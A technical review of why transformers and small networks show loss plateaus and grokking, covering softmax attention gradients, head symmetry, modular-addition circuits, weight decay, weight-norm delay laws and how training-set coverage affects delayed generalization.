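Symmetry can also create saddle points. Rawal and DeWeese trace this idea to 1995 research on two-layer networks, in which Saad and Solla, and separately Biehl and Schwarze, found plateaus that lasted until the hidden units specialized. In 2000, Fukumizu and Amari connected such plateaus to redundant units. Two units with identical weights compute the same thing and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical and act as one. If a task requires two different features, a small initial difference between the units has to grow before the loss can fall further.

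Attention heads behave similarly in experiments by Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. In their data, each token depends on the 12 tokens before it, which form three groups of four with different amounts of influence. A one-layer transformer with three heads had enough heads to use one for each group, but at step 60 all three attended mainly to the most influential group. One had moved to the second group by step 300, and by step 1,000 each head covered a different group.

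In a simplified version of the model, Yüksel and colleagues started the value matrices at zero and drew the initial attention weights from ranges of different widths. The model learned more slowly when the range was narrower, because the heads started out more alike. With a range of zero, the heads were identical, and the model learned only the first pattern. When all three groups had equal influence, the model learned one pattern and then the other two together, in two stages instead of three.

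Yüksel and colleagues' theory covers a regression version of the task under gradient flow. If the heads differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at the start, the difference grows no faster than exponentially, so they stay close together for a time at least proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The theory gives conditions under which a head that starts to move away ends up at the second pattern. It also predicts that the other heads' value matrices will change to cancel the errors this head makes on the way, which they saw in the simplified transformer too.

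Symmetry between heads can explain a plateau between two stages, but the first plateau can occur without it. The toy model and Gopalani and Hu's main model both plateau with only one head.

### Whether softmax causes the plateau

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the slow learning to the softmax. In their image task, the model has to compare two digits to find out which piece of clothing to classify. The digits are always 1 or 2, in random colours, and appear in the same two corners of every image.

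The model could recognize the digits but failed to compare them. Probes could decode each digit from every layer, even in a run that never improved, but in that run they could not decode the location of the correct piece of clothing. The attention maps showed that the early layers were not attending to the digits.

Softmax makes this hard to correct. If position $j$ has the score $s_j$ and receives attention $A_j$, then

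$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(1 - A_j).$$

The factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ is 0.25 when the attention $\alpha$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $\alpha$ is 0.01. A position that receives little attention therefore has little influence on the gradient that could increase that attention. The toy model contains the same factor.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that, in the first layer, the gradients for the query and key matrices were roughly 3 to 10 times smaller than those for the value matrix. The key gradients also came mostly from the clothing, so they helped the model recognize clothing but did little to move attention to the digits. Attention was low and even over the digits, though not uniform over the whole image, a pattern they call "local uniform attention".

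To test the explanation, they changed the temperature $\tau$, which divides the scores before the softmax. Its default value here is 8, and lower values make attention more concentrated. They tried a fixed temperature of 1/3 and a schedule called Heat Treatment, which raises it from 1/3 to 8 during the first half of training. They also tried NormSoftmax, which divides the scores by their standard deviation whenever that is smaller than $\tau$.

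| Method | Runs that improved | Average epoch of the jump | Runs that improved on a harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default softmax | 7 of 10 | 207 | 0 of 4 |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 | 0 of 4 |
| Temperature of 1/3 | 10 of 10 | 67 | 1 of 4 |
| Heat Treatment | 10 of 10 | 74 | 1 of 4 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 | 3 of 4 |

The averages include only runs that improved. In the harder version, the digit and the clothing in each row swap places at random. Rescaling the gradients did not help there, perhaps because it strengthens the gradient from the clothing as much as that from the digits. NormSoftmax was the most reliable method across learning rates, succeeding in all 36 runs, while the default succeeded in 4. RoBERTa, a language model, also made its sudden improvement on Wikipedia text earlier with NormSoftmax.

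These results show that the scale of the attention scores matters, but not that the softmax slows learning. Lowering the temperature from 8 to 1/3 multiplies every score by 24, which has the same effect on the initial attention map as starting with larger query and key weights. The saddle-point theory also predicts a shorter plateau when those weights start larger. Unequal gradients fit both explanations too, because the gradient on the query weights contains the key weights as a factor and is small whenever they are.

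The strongest objection is that plateaus also occur without softmax. Gopalani and Hu used linear attention to test this and still found a plateau, as did Zhang and colleagues. Softmax may lengthen a plateau, however, as it did in Gopalani and Hu's comparison. The toy model suggests why softmax could have this effect without being necessary for a plateau. Removing the softmax would remove the factor $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, but attention would still receive no gradient while $W$ is zero.

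### A Bayesian theory of copying

Softmax may have a clearer effect on how abruptly a pattern appears as the amount of data grows. Lavie and colleagues' theory of the copying step in an induction circuit starts with a probability distribution over possible weights and calculates which attention map is most probable after $P$ training sequences, rather than following training step by step.

The calculation reduces the map for sequences of length $L$ to a mixture of two patterns:

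$$G = \hat c_1 \frac{\mathbf 1}{L} + \hat c_G \frac{G^*}{\sqrt L}.$$

The all-ones matrix $\mathbf 1$ represents equal attention to all positions, while $G^*$ represents attention to the previous token. With linear attention, the two coefficients can change separately. As $P$ increases, $\hat c_1$ first rises continuously from zero, and the model uses the overall frequencies of the tokens in the sequence. Copying then gradually replaces this strategy.

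With softmax, the attention weights in each row must add up to one, so only one coefficient is free. The theory then has two competing solutions, nearly uniform attention and copying. In the main example, nearly uniform attention is more probable until $P$ reaches about 300, where the most probable solution switches abruptly to copying. Transformers trained with Adam showed the same jump in attention and loss.

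Softmax also has an advantage in this theory, because for long sequences the model needs less data to learn to copy. The data needed grow roughly as $L \ln^2 L$ with softmax and as $L^{3/2} V^{1/2}$ with linear attention, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. However, softmax training shows less sign of progress before the model learns to copy.

Each value of $P$ stands for a separate training run, so the theory does not predict how long a plateau lasts within a run or rule out attention improving gradually before the loss drops. It also relies on very wide embeddings, long sequences and strong regularization.

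### Which weights have to learn first

In the toy model, attention cannot start to improve until the output weights have begun to align with $W^*$, which suggests that a model with trained output weights should learn faster. However, Gopalani and Hu still saw a significant plateau when they supplied a trained MLP, and it disappeared only when they supplied trained query and key matrices.

Part of the answer is already in the toy equations, which treat the two interventions very differently. Suppose again that $d = 64$ and $T = 512$, and that the plateau ends when the loss has fallen by 80%:

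| Supplied from the start | Time needed | Shape of the loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5,600 | Long plateau, then a steep drop |
| Final output weights ($w = \sqrt d$) | About 530 | Shorter plateau, then a steep drop |
| Final attention ($\alpha = 1$) | About 50 | Smooth decline from the first step |

If attention is already correct, $w$ approaches $\sqrt d$ at a rate of $(\sqrt d - w)/d$, which is greatest at the start. Attention still has to grow from $1/T$ even if the output weights are already correct, and this takes time roughly $T$. The output weights must begin to learn first, but the small initial attention still delays learning after that.

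This explains why a plateau could remain, but not why the trained MLP made so little difference. The MLP is probably the wrong counterpart to $W$. In a transformer, the attention weight $A_{ij}$ receives the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i^\top\, W_O W_V\, h_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention layer's output at position $i$. The value and output matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, act directly on what attention retrieves, as $W$ does in the toy model. If they are random, the gradient gives attention little guidance, even when the MLP after them is already trained.

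The model that Han and Ghoshdastidar trained to detect a target symbol fits this interpretation, because each of its output weights $\beta_i$ combines the value matrix with the final linear layer. If $\gamma_i$ is the total attention to symbol $i$ and $a_i$ is that symbol's attention score, the output $f$ changes with the score as

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} = \gamma_i \Big(\beta_i - \sum_j \gamma_j \beta_j\Big).$$

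If all the output weights are equal, the bracket is zero and attention receives no gradient, because attending to one symbol is no more useful than attending to another.

Han and Ghoshdastidar also proved that the order of updates matters in this model. If attention starts uniform, updating it once and then training the output weights for any length of time fails for at least one target symbol, whatever the initial output weights. Updating the output weights once, then attention once, and then training the output weights further can bring the loss as close to zero as desired. In ordinary joint training with 50 symbols, the target's lead in attention, out of a possible 1, reached 0.1 only at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127.

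Studies of small initial weights agree that attention patterns develop later than other parts of the model. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) finds that the query and key matrices stay small early in training, and analyses their later growth with the value and feedforward weights held fixed. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) proves for a simplified model that the query and key matrices remain near their initial size while other weights align. In the equations of Yüksel and colleagues, attention starts out uniform, and the value matrices begin to change immediately while the attention weights initially do not. Only this last result identifies the value matrices specifically as changing before attention.

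The most direct test would be to supply trained value and output matrices without a trained attention map. Gopalani and Hu, in their main comparison, supplied these matrices only together with the query and key matrices. The clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues come closer to this test. They supplied the label copying that the value and output matrices perform in an induction head, and the plateau became much shorter but did not disappear. The toy equations predict the same for $W$.

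This order does not always hold. Based on the exception with two target symbols and four heads, Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that the order matters most in narrow, shallow models. In another of their tasks, the model must determine whether certain pairs of letters occur an even number of times. On that task, the output weights were ahead only briefly, and attention finished learning first.

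## How grokking delays generalization after the training data are fitted

Slow learning of attention patterns can keep the training loss high, but in grokking the training loss is already low when the model begins to generalize. The best-understood case is an experiment on modular addition by Nanda and colleagues. They identified the algorithm the trained model uses, which let them track how it developed during training, long before test performance improved.

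### The modular addition experiment

The model is a one-layer transformer that reads two numbers and an equals sign and must output their sum modulo 113. It has four attention heads, vectors of length 128 and an MLP with 512 neurons. The training set holds 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every step uses the whole training set, so one epoch is one step.

The optimizer is AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each step multiplies every weight by 0.999 before adding the gradient's contribution. With no gradient, the weights would shrink to 37% of their original size in 1,000 steps.

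Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, while the test loss stayed high. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In all five runs with different random seeds, the model had memorized the training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but it generalized at different times.

### Addition as rotation

The finished model represents each input $a$ as a rotation by the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/113$, where the whole number $k$ is called a frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Full turns don't change where a rotation ends, so sums that differ by 113 end at the same place, as addition modulo 113 requires. With $k=1$, the numbers 100 and 20 give 120/113 of a turn, which ends at the same place as 7/113 of a turn, and 7 is the correct answer.

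The embeddings supply the sine and cosine of each angle. The attention layer and the MLP combine them according to the identity

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

and a similar one for the sine. The output weights then score every possible answer $c$ by

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c) = \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)\cos\theta_c + \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\sin\theta_c,$$

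which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.

A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 is off by 112/113 of a turn and still scores 0.998. At $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The main model uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of them from its outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except these five lowered it by 70%. Models with other seeds chose other frequencies but used the same algorithm.

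### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used this knowledge to define two progress measures. The restricted loss is the model's loss when only the key frequencies are kept in its outputs, so it measures how well the rotation algorithm works by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only those frequencies are removed, and it stays low as long as the model relies on memorization, which is spread over all frequencies.

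| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the ordinary training and test losses hardly change, but the model increasingly uses the rotation algorithm for its training examples, and the sum of squared weights falls. The memorized solution still causes errors on unseen pairs. Test performance jumps only in the cleanup phase, when weight decay removes the memorized solution and the weights shrink faster.

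*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* finds a similar gap in a solvable model. Even when the model's coefficient for the useful feature is almost right, its remaining fit to irrelevant features can keep test accuracy below a given level.

Like the attention progress measure, these two losses require knowing the final solution. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will happen.

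### What drives learning at perfect accuracy

Perfect accuracy leaves some cross-entropy to reduce. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, express it through the margin $m$, the lead of the correct answer's score over the combined score of all the others:

$$L = \ln(1+e^{-m}), \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

Here $z$ is the score of the correct answer, and the second expression is the size of the gradient that raises it. At a margin of 5, the loss and the gradient are both about 0.007, and at a margin of 10 they are about 0.00005. With Adam, even gradients this small can move the weights noticeably.

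Scaling up all the scores increases the margin but usually requires larger weights, while weight decay shrinks them. Training therefore favors solutions that reach the same training loss with smaller weights. According to Nanda and colleagues, the rotation algorithm is such a solution, and the model can strengthen it while keeping its training loss roughly constant.

On a plateau, the model's errors are still large. In the invented abrupt-learning run, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 5%, so the push on that answer's score is 0.95 for every example, compared with only 0.01 in the invented grokking run once the model has memorized the data. The weights on a plateau still receive a weak gradient, because the errors cancel across examples or are multiplied by other weights that are still small. After memorization, the gradient is weak because the errors themselves are tiny.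 A plateau can end without weight decay, as it did for Gopalani and Hu, because learning the missing solution would still lower the training loss.

### Training without weight decay

When Nanda and colleagues turned weight decay off, the model did not grok. The excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the rotation circuit never formed. More weight decay made grokking faster: it took about 20,000 epochs at a strength of 0.3, 5,000–10,000 at 1 and 3,000 at 3. (The sentence in their appendix that gives these figures swaps the first and the last, contradicting its own statement that more weight decay speeds up grokking.)

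Dropout, another kind of regularization, produced grokking in all three runs when it randomly switched off 20% or 50% of the MLP neurons during training. An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, never did. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay and dropout both favour computations spread over many neurons, as the rotation algorithm requires, while an L1 penalty favours computations that use few.

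Rounding error causes some failures to grok without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that after perfect training accuracy, the gradient mostly scales up the scores without changing any prediction. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding a positive number smaller than about $2^{-24}$ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged, and $e^{-m}$ is that small once the margin $m$ has grown past about 16.6. The computed probability of the correct answer is then exactly 1, so the gradient with respect to its score is exactly 0.

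Prieto and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With the usual softmax, it stayed at chance on the test data. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the network grokked the task, and its weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) rose substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of the gradient that only scales up the scores, and the network generalized quickly without first overfitting. This is good evidence that scaling up the scores contributes to the delay.

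Barron and colleagues kept the standard loss and corrected only its arithmetic. They trained a two-layer network without weight decay to compute $a^2+b^2$ modulo 97. Test accuracy rose to 61% with the usual code, then fell to 23% when the margin reached the rounding limit. It reached 85% with the corrected code. But rounding may not explain the original failure, because Barron and colleagues report that Nanda and colleagues computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic, which moves the limit to a margin of about 36.7.

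### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) develop the idea that weight decay selects the generalizing solution. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm. In their account, grokking requires a generalizing circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. In a simulation with one adjustable strength for each circuit, test loss never fell if the generalizing circuit was less efficient, and it fell along with training loss if the two circuits learned equally fast.

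The theory also explains why the circuits differ in efficiency. A memorizing circuit has to store every additional training example, so it needs larger weights to answer all of them with the same confidence. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer for new examples, so it does not need to change. Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions on modular addition, using networks trained on random labels as examples of pure memorization.

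Memorization should therefore be the more efficient solution when the training set is small enough. From this, Varma and colleagues predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing if it continues training on only a few of its examples. In their experiment, test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the remaining set was below a critical size. This size was the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. When they trained new networks on sets slightly above the estimated critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs settled at an intermediate test accuracy.

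Ungrokking is the strongest evidence for this account because the network's general solution was already correct on all the remaining examples. Switching to memorization could not improve training accuracy, so something else must have favoured the switch.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete, because grokking also occurs without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent may have a bias similar to that of weight decay. They also do not explain why the generalizing circuit develops slowly. In their simulation, they made it slow by defining each circuit's strength as the product of two numbers and giving the generalizing circuit a much smaller starting value. Products of small weights also cause plateaus near saddle points. The delay in grokking may therefore include a plateau in the growth of the generalizing circuit. The training loss would not show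 this plateau because memorization has already lowered the loss.

### From lazy to rich training

Kumar and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't need weight decay. It starts from lazy training, in which the weights $w$ stay so close to their initial values $w_0$ that the network behaves like a linear model:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The gradient on the right acts as a fixed set of features of the input $x$, and training only changes how much each one contributes. In rich training, the features also change. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits its training data with the initial features and learns better ones only later.

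Their main example is a regression task with the target $y = \tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$, where $\beta$ is a fixed direction. The network has $N$ neurons and computes

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i + \frac{\epsilon}{2}h_i^2\right), \qquad h_i = w_i\cdot x.$$

The target has no linear part, so the first term in the bracket does not help generalization. The network still began by fitting a linear function to the training data, which raised the test loss. After 1,000–2,000 epochs, its weights started to align with $\beta$, and the test loss fell. The researchers used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weight norm increased during training.

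When the factor $\alpha$ is large, a tiny change in the weights has a large effect on the output, so the network can fit the data before its features change. Increasing $\alpha$ lengthened the delay in generalization, and a small $\alpha$ removed it. A smaller $\epsilon$, which makes the initial features less suited to the task, also lengthened the delay.

Changing $\alpha$ had the same effect on Nanda and colleagues' transformer, where a low value eliminated grokking, so the account extends well beyond the regression example. The experiment kept the original task, loss and optimizer, so it shows that laziness affects the delay in that setup, but it doesn't show that weight decay is unnecessary. Kumar and colleagues found grokking without weight decay in a two-layer network trained on modular addition. They used squared error, which does not keep decreasing as the outputs for correct answers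 grow.

Grokking can also occur without a change of features. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) analyses grokking in ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on squared weights. It also describes earlier work in which grokking arises from weight decay alone. In that work, the model first fits the data as if there were no penalty, and the penalty affects the solution only later.

### Weight norm and the length of the delay

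If weight decay has to shrink the weights before the model can generalize, the delay should depend on how far they must shrink. Khanh, Hoa and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive the relation

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2},$$

where the norms are those of the weights at memorization and after grokking. The shrinking rate $\gamma$ is the learning rate times the weight decay for plain stochastic gradient descent, and at least that for AdamW. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 and a tenfold drop in the squared norm, the right-hand side is about 2,300 steps. Doubling the weight decay would halve the delay.

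The group's 293 training runs agreed well with this prediction, but a broader survey fit it less closely. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained 384 configurations of a network with two hidden layers on modular arithmetic. Doubling the weight decay shortened the time to generalization by a factor of about 1.6, and doubling the learning rate shortened it by a factor of about 1.4. But Kataria measured this time from the start of training, so it includes the time needed to memorize.

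These are correlations between settings and delays. Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, intervened on the norm directly. When their two-layer networks trained freely on addition modulo 59, they generalized as the norm came down to about 55, whatever share of the pairs was in the training set. In other runs, the researchers rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple $\rho$ of this value:

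| Norm held at | Multiple $\rho$ | Median steps until grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

Up to $\rho = 1.25$, the time grew roughly as $e^{7.6\rho}$, so each increase of 0.1 in $\rho$ about doubled it. Raising the learning rate eightfold had a smaller effect, shortening the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon restored their usual norm.

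The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so they do not have to reach a norm of 55 to generalize. The group treats the exponential law as a complement to the logarithmic one, which describes weights that are free to shrink. But the experiment also shows that a network can generalize without any fall in its total norm if training lasts long enough, although a large norm slows this down.

The effect depends on the architecture. In a small attention model, the delay rose about twice as steeply with $\rho$. When the model included LayerNorm, an operation that rescales internal vectors to a standard size, holding the norm of any group of weights fixed had only a weak effect. With LayerNorm, the size of most weights no longer determines the size of the outputs. A related paper from the same group, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), compared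 runs with matched norms and concluded that a fall in spectral entropy is the more immediate sign of generalization. Spectral entropy measures how evenly a representation is spread over its possible directions.

### Noise-driven escape

The accounts above describe a network moving gradually from one solution to another. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* instead describes a network stuck in a metastable state, a local minimum that it can leave only when random noise carries it over a barrier. The noise comes from computing each gradient on a small batch of examples.

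The study uses a three-layer linear network with a penalty on squared weights and a task with two features. If $\lambda$ is how strongly the whole network represents a feature, the penalty for that feature is proportional to $\lambda^{2/3}$. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the penalty rises much faster than the benefit of fitting the data, which is proportional to $\lambda$. Learning a little of the feature therefore raises the total loss, even when learning all of it would lower the loss.

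Networks with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. The researchers then set a trap. They took a network that a stronger penalty had limited to one feature, weakened the penalty and continued training. The network needed about 5,500 epochs to learn the other feature, and then did so abruptly. Across different learning rates $\eta$, the average escape time $\tau$ followed the law for particles that cross a barrier through heat:

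$$\ln \tau = \ln \tau_0 + c\,\frac{B}{\eta},$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $\tau_0$ and $c$ are constants. A lower learning rate means less noise and an exponentially longer wait.

This is convincing evidence of how a network leaves such a trap, but weak evidence that grokking involves one. The researchers put the network into the trap on purpose, and networks with random starting weights avoided it. Nanda and colleagues also used the full training set at every step, so their runs had no batch noise that could push a network out of a trap.

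Papers disagree about whether generalizing solutions are hard to reach. *A Stochastic--Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) describes memorizing solutions as a shell around a compact core of generalizing ones, with training lingering near the shell before it escapes. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports an entropy analysis where generalizing states occupy a much larger volume than memorizing ones, with no bottleneck between them. The paper attributes the delay to slow movement under the weak gradients that remain after memorization, but notes that it does not examine the training dynamics directly.

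### Where the accounts conflict

The studies conflict most clearly over weight decay and the weight norm. Khanh, Hoa and colleagues prove that a delay requires the memorizing solution to have a larger norm than the generalizing one, but their proof assumes regularized training. It therefore doesn't cover the runs of Kumar and colleagues and of Prieto and colleagues, which had no weight decay and a rising norm. Those runs do rule out shrinking weights as a general explanation of grokking.

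Lazy-to-rich dynamics do not easily explain ungrokking, since it is not obvious why a network would lose good features it has already learned. Circuit efficiency explains ungrokking but not why the general solution arrives late. The two accounts are compatible if weight decay determines which solution the network settles on and slow feature learning determines when the general solution becomes available. This combination is the most plausible explanation of the experiments with weight decay, but for runs without weight decay it still needs something else that favors the general solution.

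The accounts also differ in whether they could describe a plateau in the training loss:

| Account | Role of weight decay | Could it describe a plateau? |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | Selects the generalizing circuit | No, because both circuits already fit the training data |
| Lazy-to-rich training | Not required | Yes, if the initial features cannot fit the data |
| Weight-norm delay laws | Shrinks the weights, unless the norm is held fixed | No, because they concern the time after memorization |
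| Noise-driven escape | A penalty on squared weights creates the barriers | Yes, because training error can be stuck too |

Noise-driven escape describes a plateau more naturally than it describes grokking, because training and test error showed no large gap in the trapped runs with plentiful data. However, noise-driven escape cannot be the usual cause of plateaus, since theoretical models that follow the average gradient have plateaus without any noise.

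In lazy-to-rich training, grokking occurs when the initial features can fit the training set. Training loss then falls early, and the model generalizes only later, when its features change. If the training set is too large or varied for the initial features to fit, training loss also stays high until the features change.

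## How fresh, limited and repeated data change the learning curve

A model can grok only if it can fit its training examples without learning the general solution, and whether it can do so depends largely on which examples it sees and how often. Nanda and colleagues compared fresh and limited data by training small transformers on three tasks under each condition. Modular addition would not have allowed this comparison, because there are only 12,769 possible pairs modulo 113 and a model soon runs out of new ones.

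### Three tasks in both regimes

The first task is to add two random five-digit numbers. The second is to continue a repeated stretch of random tokens, which requires an induction circuit. The third is to read a sequence of tokens from 0 to 19, in which exactly one token is 10 or higher, and output that token. Attention can solve the third task with ten separate rules, called skip trigrams, such as "if 14 has occurred, output 14".

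| Task | Model | New examples at every step | Fixed training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-digit addition | One layer with an MLP | Several joint drops, one for each output digit | Grokking with 700 examples |
| Repeated subsequences | Two attention layers | One joint drop, as induction heads form | Grokking with 512 examples |
| Skip trigrams | One attention layer | One joint drop, as the model learns all ten rules | Grokking with 512 examples |

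With fresh data, training and test loss coincided on all three tasks, so the drops were cases of abrupt learning. In the addition task, the loss on each of the six output digits fell at a different time. The first drop began around step 150, and the second came around step 270. The second drop did not show in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of the first.

With a fixed training set, training and test loss first diverged, and test loss dropped sharply later. Within each task, only the supply of data changed, so that change must account for the difference.

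### Phase transition, limited data and regularization

Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking combines a phase transition, limited data and regularization. They use "phase transition" to mean that a model gains an ability rapidly after a period of little progress. This happens with fresh data too, because the general solution is hard to reach. When data are limited, the model can also memorize the examples, which is an easier way to lower the training loss. Regularization, such as weight decay, then favours the general solution because it needs smaller weights for the same training loss. On this view, the late drop in grokking is the same kind of event as the drop in abrupt learning, except that memorization has already lowered the training loss.

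The role of limited data has the best support. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus and the share of pairs in the training set for modular addition:

| Modulus | Share of pairs used for training | Number of training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 843 | No generalization with a weight decay of 1, grokking with 5 |
| 113 | 10% or 20% | 1,277 or 2,554 | No grokking within 40,000 epochs |
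| 113 | 30–50% | 3,831–6,385 | Grokking, sooner with more data |
| 113 | 60% or more | 7,661 or more | Immediate generalization |
| 401 | 5% or 10% | 8,040 or 16,080 | Overfitting without later generalization |
| 401 | 20% or 30% | 32,160 or 48,240 | Immediate generalization |

Grokking therefore occurs in a middle range, with enough data to favour the general solution but not enough to rule out memorization. This range depends on more than the number of examples. With a modulus of 401, a model trained on 16,080 pairs memorized them and never generalized, while with a modulus of 113, a model trained on only 7,661 pairs generalized immediately. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking with a modulus of 401, but they did not test training on between 10% and 20% of the pairs, where it might occur.

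The evidence on whether grokking requires regularization is mixed. The experiments on the three tasks all used weight decay, so they do not test whether it is necessary. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition models needed either weight decay or dropout to grok, but other networks have grokked without weight decay.

The role of the phase transition has been tested least. All three tasks show a sharp drop in loss with fresh data, so the comparison includes no task that the model learns smoothly. Grokking also occurs in ridge regression, a linear model with no circuit of interdependent parts. So a phase transition may explain why the test loss falls so steeply in these transformers, but a delay can arise without one.

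### Same dataset size, different examples

How much a model can learn about a task from a training set also depends on how much the examples overlap. Tian and colleagues showed this on modular addition, keeping the number of training examples fixed.

Their explanation uses low-loss regions. The low-loss region of a dataset $D$ contains all settings of the weights $\theta$ whose loss on $D$ is at or below a chosen threshold:

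$$S(D) = \{\theta : L(\theta, D) \le L_{\text{th}}\}.$$

The training and validation sets each have a region of weights that fit that set, and weights where the two regions overlap generalize. In a grokking run, the weights first enter the part of the training region outside the overlap, where they fit only the training data, and reach the overlap much later. Tian and colleagues conclude that grokking requires the two regions to differ sufficiently. In their account, the learning rate and weight decay affect only the route training takes.

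This condition is almost true by definition, because if every setting that fits the training data also fits the validation data, validation performance cannot lag far behind training performance. The more informative prediction is that choosing different training examples can prevent grokking.

Tian and colleagues studied addition modulo 97, which has 9,409 ordered pairs, and normally trained on a random half. Because 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3, knowing the answer for one order gives the answer for the other. They therefore made a second split that always kept both orders in the same half, with 4,705 pairs in one half and 4,704 in the other. The model and training settings stayed the same. The model grokked with the random split, but with the paired split its validation accuracy stayed low throughout 150,000 epochs. The result was similar across ten random seeds and different paired splits.

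The two splits cover different numbers of sums when order does not count. There are 97 × 98 / 2 = 4,753 unordered pairs, including 97 doubles such as 5 + 5. For two different numbers, the chance that a random half split puts neither order in the training set is about ½ × ½ = 25%, so it covers about 75% of these pairs. It also covers half of the doubles, which gives a total coverage of

$$\frac{4656 \times 0.75 + 97 \times 0.5}{4753} \approx 0.745.$$

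The paired split covers only 50%. (Tian and colleagues give 0.747 for the random split because their formula averages over ordered pairs.) The random split also makes validation easier, because about half of its validation pairs are training pairs in reverse order. A model could answer these by recalling a training sum and ignoring the order, a shortcut that the paired split removes.

Tian and colleagues then varied the coverage in two ways, by changing the size of a random training set and by changing the share of mirrored pairs that stayed together:

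| Training set | Reported coverage | Complete grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Random 50% | 0.747 | Yes |
| Random 45% | 0.695 | Yes |
| Half of the data, 60% of mirrored pairs together | 0.680 | Yes |
| Half of the data, 70% of mirrored pairs together | 0.648 | No |
| Random 40% | 0.637 | No |
| Half of the data, all mirrored pairs together | 0.500 | No |

Coverage predicts the result better than dataset size does. Simple counting gives a coverage of about 0.70 for the split with 60% together, which would not change this conclusion. But the threshold near 0.65 is not a general property of modular addition. Nanda and colleagues' model grokked on a random 30% of the pairs modulo 113, which covers only about 51% of the unordered pairs. Their model had one layer and strong weight decay, whereas Tian and colleagues used two layers, dropout and no weight decay. The coverage needed therefore seems to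 depend on the model and its training settings.

### What happens as the dataset grows

Each new example further constrains the weights, so a larger dataset should leave fewer ways to fit the training data without generalizing. Tian and colleagues tested this on $x^y$ modulo 1997, with $x$ and $y$ both below $n$. Increasing $n$ from 97 to 1997 adds examples without changing the earlier ones. For each $n$, they trained models with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They classified a run as grokking if validation accuracy was below 50% when training accuracy first reached 95%, and both ended at 95% or more.

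As $n$ increased, runs that only memorized became rarer and eventually disappeared, while more runs learned the training and validation data together. None of the runs grokked. Tian and colleagues suggest that the training set became too large to memorize before it contained enough information for the model to learn this difficult task. When they made the task easier by changing the modulus to 997, grokking appeared at $n$ = 197, 397 and 597 but not at 97 or 797, so it was again limited to intermediate values.

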